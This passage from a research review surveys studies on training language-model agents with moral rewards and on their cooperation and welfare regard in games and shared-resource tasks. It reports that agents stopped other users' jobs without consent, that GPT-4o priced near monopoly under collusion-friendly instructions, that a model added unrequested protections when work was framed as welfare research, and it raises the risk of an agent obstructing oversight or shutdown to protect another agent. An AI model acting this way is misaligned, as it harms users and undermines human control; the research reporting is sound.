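Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, applied the moral rewards from their earlier work to a language model. They trained Gemma2-2b, a small Google model, in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with three kinds of reward: selfish, utilitarian, and rule-based, which penalises defecting against a cooperator. Training on the moral rewards could produce cooperation. A model first trained on its own payoffs could also unlearn selfish play when the researchers switched it to a moral reward.

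Piche and colleagues found that training with selfish reward erased cooperative habits, while the moral reward used here reversed selfish ones. These results suggest that a model's most recent reward can outweigh what it learned before. If so, training a model for individual success may undo the concern for others that a developer instilled earlier, though neither experiment tested that sequence.

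Tennant and colleagues then tried the trained models in four other simple games. Only some of the strategies carried over. Testing other games is important because the Prisoner's Dilemma can't show whether a model weighs payoffs or has just learned to choose the cooperative action.

The game of Chicken can distinguish a utilitarian agent from one that follows the rule against defecting on cooperators. With the payoffs used in the Melting Pot experiments, the two players get a total of 6 if both cooperate and 7 if only one defects. A utilitarian agent should therefore defect against a reliable cooperator, while the rule-following agent should cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, the utilitarian agent should also cooperate with a cooperator, because the total is 6 if it does and 5 if it doesn't.

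*MoralReason* (2025) criticises earlier work for testing trained models only on games similar to those used in training. It describes a method that rewards a model for reasoning and deciding according to a chosen moral framework, and tests the trained model on new written dilemmas. Utilitarian training raised the score for agreement with the framework from 0.207 to 0.964, and rule-based training raised it from 0.207 to 0.657. Training in virtue ethics was less successful.

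This is broader transfer than from one matrix game to another, but the model's choices were hypothetical. It gave up no payoff, and no co-player could exploit it. A high score therefore doesn't establish that the model would keep sharing in a game where sharing reduces its own payoff.

Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, found that the behaviour models learned from moral rewards largely, but not completely, held up under adversarial pressure. It held up most clearly in the largest model tested.

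### Learning from calculated choices instead of rewards

A designer can also work out which choices a preference implies and train a model to imitate them. Lu and colleagues did this with GPT-4o in work first published in July 2025. They wrote 400 examples for each of two kinds of player, all from a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first. Each example gave the payoffs, a step-by-step calculation and the best choice.

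One kind of player maximises its own expected payoff. The other, *homo moralis*, also asks what it would get if the other player behaved in the same way. With a moral weight κ, its objective is

(1 − κ) × own expected payoff + κ × own payoff if both act alike

In an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, cooperating against a cooperator is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5(1 − κ) + κ = 5 − 4κ, so cooperation is better when κ is above 0.5. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 3κ and defecting is worth 1, so cooperation is better when κ is above one third. Lu and colleagues set κ to 0.5.

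Like the rewards for particular acts, this is not strictly an other-regarding preference, because the formula does not depend on what the other player receives.

After training, the models played the original game and two others. The results are averages over six sets of payoffs per game.

| Decision | People | GPT-4o | Trained on selfish choices | Trained on moral choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
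| Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperates when moving first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperates after the other cooperates | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperates after the other defects | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Trust game: invests | 44% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Trust game: returns money to the investor | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Ultimatum game: accepts an unequal offer | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

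The clearest change was in how the models responded to a player who had just cooperated. The selfish model always defected, while the moral model usually cooperated. How often the moral model cooperated in these cases depended on the payoffs. It did so only 32% of the time when the reward for mutual cooperation was lowest, and every time in the other five versions of the game.

Outside the training game, however, the selfish version often failed to maximise its payoff. It returned money in the trust game more than half the time, although keeping it always paid more. In the ultimatum game, it refused every offer of 15 points, even though refusing left it with 10. People accepted that offer 81% of the time.

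The model also made mistakes in the game it had trained on. It always cooperated when moving first. In one version, it did so even though it predicted that the other player would cooperate about half the time whatever the model did, which made cooperating worth about 28 points to it and defecting about 50. Lu and colleagues suggest that the training set contained too many cases where cooperating first was the right answer.

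The moral version, too, kept some of GPT-4o's original tendencies after training on a few hundred calculated choices. Its estimated moral weight rose from 0.05 to 0.41, close to the target of 0.5, but its guilt weight fell only from 0.61 to 0.44, even though the training examples contained no guilt.

Two companies setting prices face something like a social dilemma, except that cooperating hurts their customers. Lu and colleagues tested the models as competing sellers. When the instructions implicitly encouraged collusion, ordinary GPT-4o charged the most, close to a monopoly price, and the moral version charged the least. When the instructions emphasised competition, the moral version charged less than the standard competitive price. A social term that counts only the other seller's profit would push prices up, so the designer has to decide whose welfare to include in the objective.

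*You Only Align Once* (2026) trains "seed agents" by imitation, meaning them to spread cooperation through a group. The training examples come from Kimi-K2, which scored 127 out of 150 for group welfare in a cooperation game where Qwen3-14B scored 25. The researchers kept examples in which the model cooperated and explained its choice in terms of collective welfare, whatever its opponent did. They also asked it to remain principled after being exploited. A model that imitates these examples too closely could become an unconditional cooperator, with the same weakness as the agents trained on a summed reward.

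Instructions can change a model's behaviour without training, but the results are mixed. When Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o to be either purely selfish or partly moral, it cooperated at high rates in both cases and responded poorly to payoffs. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* reports more success with giving models a social value orientation, which made their choices more like people's.

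### Concern for others in existing models

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested five released models in seven settings for behaviour that seemed to take another AI agent's possible welfare into account, such as comforting a struggling agent or giving up computing time so that another could work. The tests don't depend on whether AI systems have any welfare, which is disputed. Because the study didn't train any models, it can show whether they already behave as if others' welfare matters, but not what a welfare reward would add.

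Claude Opus 4.8 met the criterion in 38% of cases, and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K3 did so in 27% to 32%. These averages combine very different acts. Claude offered comfort more readily than material help, while GPT did the opposite. Grok almost never comforted another agent, yet it gave up its own place in a queue for computing time more readily than any other model. A designer interested in shared resources would learn more from the queue results than from the overall average.

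Claude sometimes behaved as if it gave weight to others' welfare. When it monitored conversations between agents, it could step in to stop one agent abusing another, but doing so left other conversations unchecked. Claude always stepped in when fewer than three conversations would go unchecked, and did so less often as that number rose. These results come from the three test conversations, out of six, in which the number left unchecked affected Claude's choice.

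A fixed weight on others' payoffs can't explain how Claude responds to labels. In one test, Cassel and colleagues varied the actual model that needed resources and the name shown to Claude. Claude shared in 51% of cases when GPT-5.5 appeared under the name Opus 4.8, but in only 15% when Opus 4.8 appeared under the name GPT-5.5. The name clearly affected how often Claude shared, but the actual model had no significant effect.

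A model asked to design an experiment on another model raised more concerns and added more protections when the user described the work as AI welfare research than when the user called it safety research or gave no reason. An agent trained with a social term would have the same objective under each description, though it might still misjudge how the other agent was doing.

Cassel and colleagues could not establish why the models behaved this way. The cause could be concern for the other agent, general helpfulness, imitation of human manners or an assumption that the agents share a goal. The researchers also warn that an agent may have an incentive to obstruct human oversight if it treats monitoring or shutdown as harmful to another agent.

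Results from simple games are less favourable. According to Cassel and colleagues, *CoopEval* (2026) found that current leading models default to defection unless a mechanism such as a contract supports cooperation. *CoopEval* also warns that straightforward ways of making models more prosocial may not withstand real incentives or growing capabilities. Piche and colleagues' results support the concern about incentives, since individual reward removed cooperative habits in every model family they trained.

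#### Separate agents for separate users

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied what happens when several people each send an agent to use the same resource. They compared a team of agents, each serving one user, with a single agent serving everyone. The table shows how the teams did when their agents could exchange messages. Scores are percentages of the best possible result, except in the clinic, where they are percentages of successful bookings.

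| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for a software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In a fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips. A single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as a team did.

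Selfishness explains only part of these results, even though they look like a social dilemma. In the computing task, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the clinic, an agent in the Opus 5 team often had all the information needed to book an urgent patient, but nobody made the booking.

GPT and Qwen agents stopped or reduced other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode, while Opus 5 agents never did. But within the same scenario, episodes with this interference usually scored higher than those without it, probably because some agent was at least deciding which jobs mattered most. Leaving others' jobs alone was therefore not enough to produce a good result for the group.

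Changes to instructions and software helped considerably. Clearer booking instructions raised the Opus 5 clinic team's score from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. In the meal and travel tasks, Paliskara and colleagues blocked agents from completing an order until they had read their messages. Opus 5 teams then succeeded in 73% of the episodes they had previously failed, compared with 46% when they repeated those episodes without the block.

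Paliskara and colleagues suggest that future work should train agents to consider the welfare of other agents and their users. Such training might discourage an agent from cancelling someone else's job. It would help less when an agent places an order before reading a message about what another user wants.
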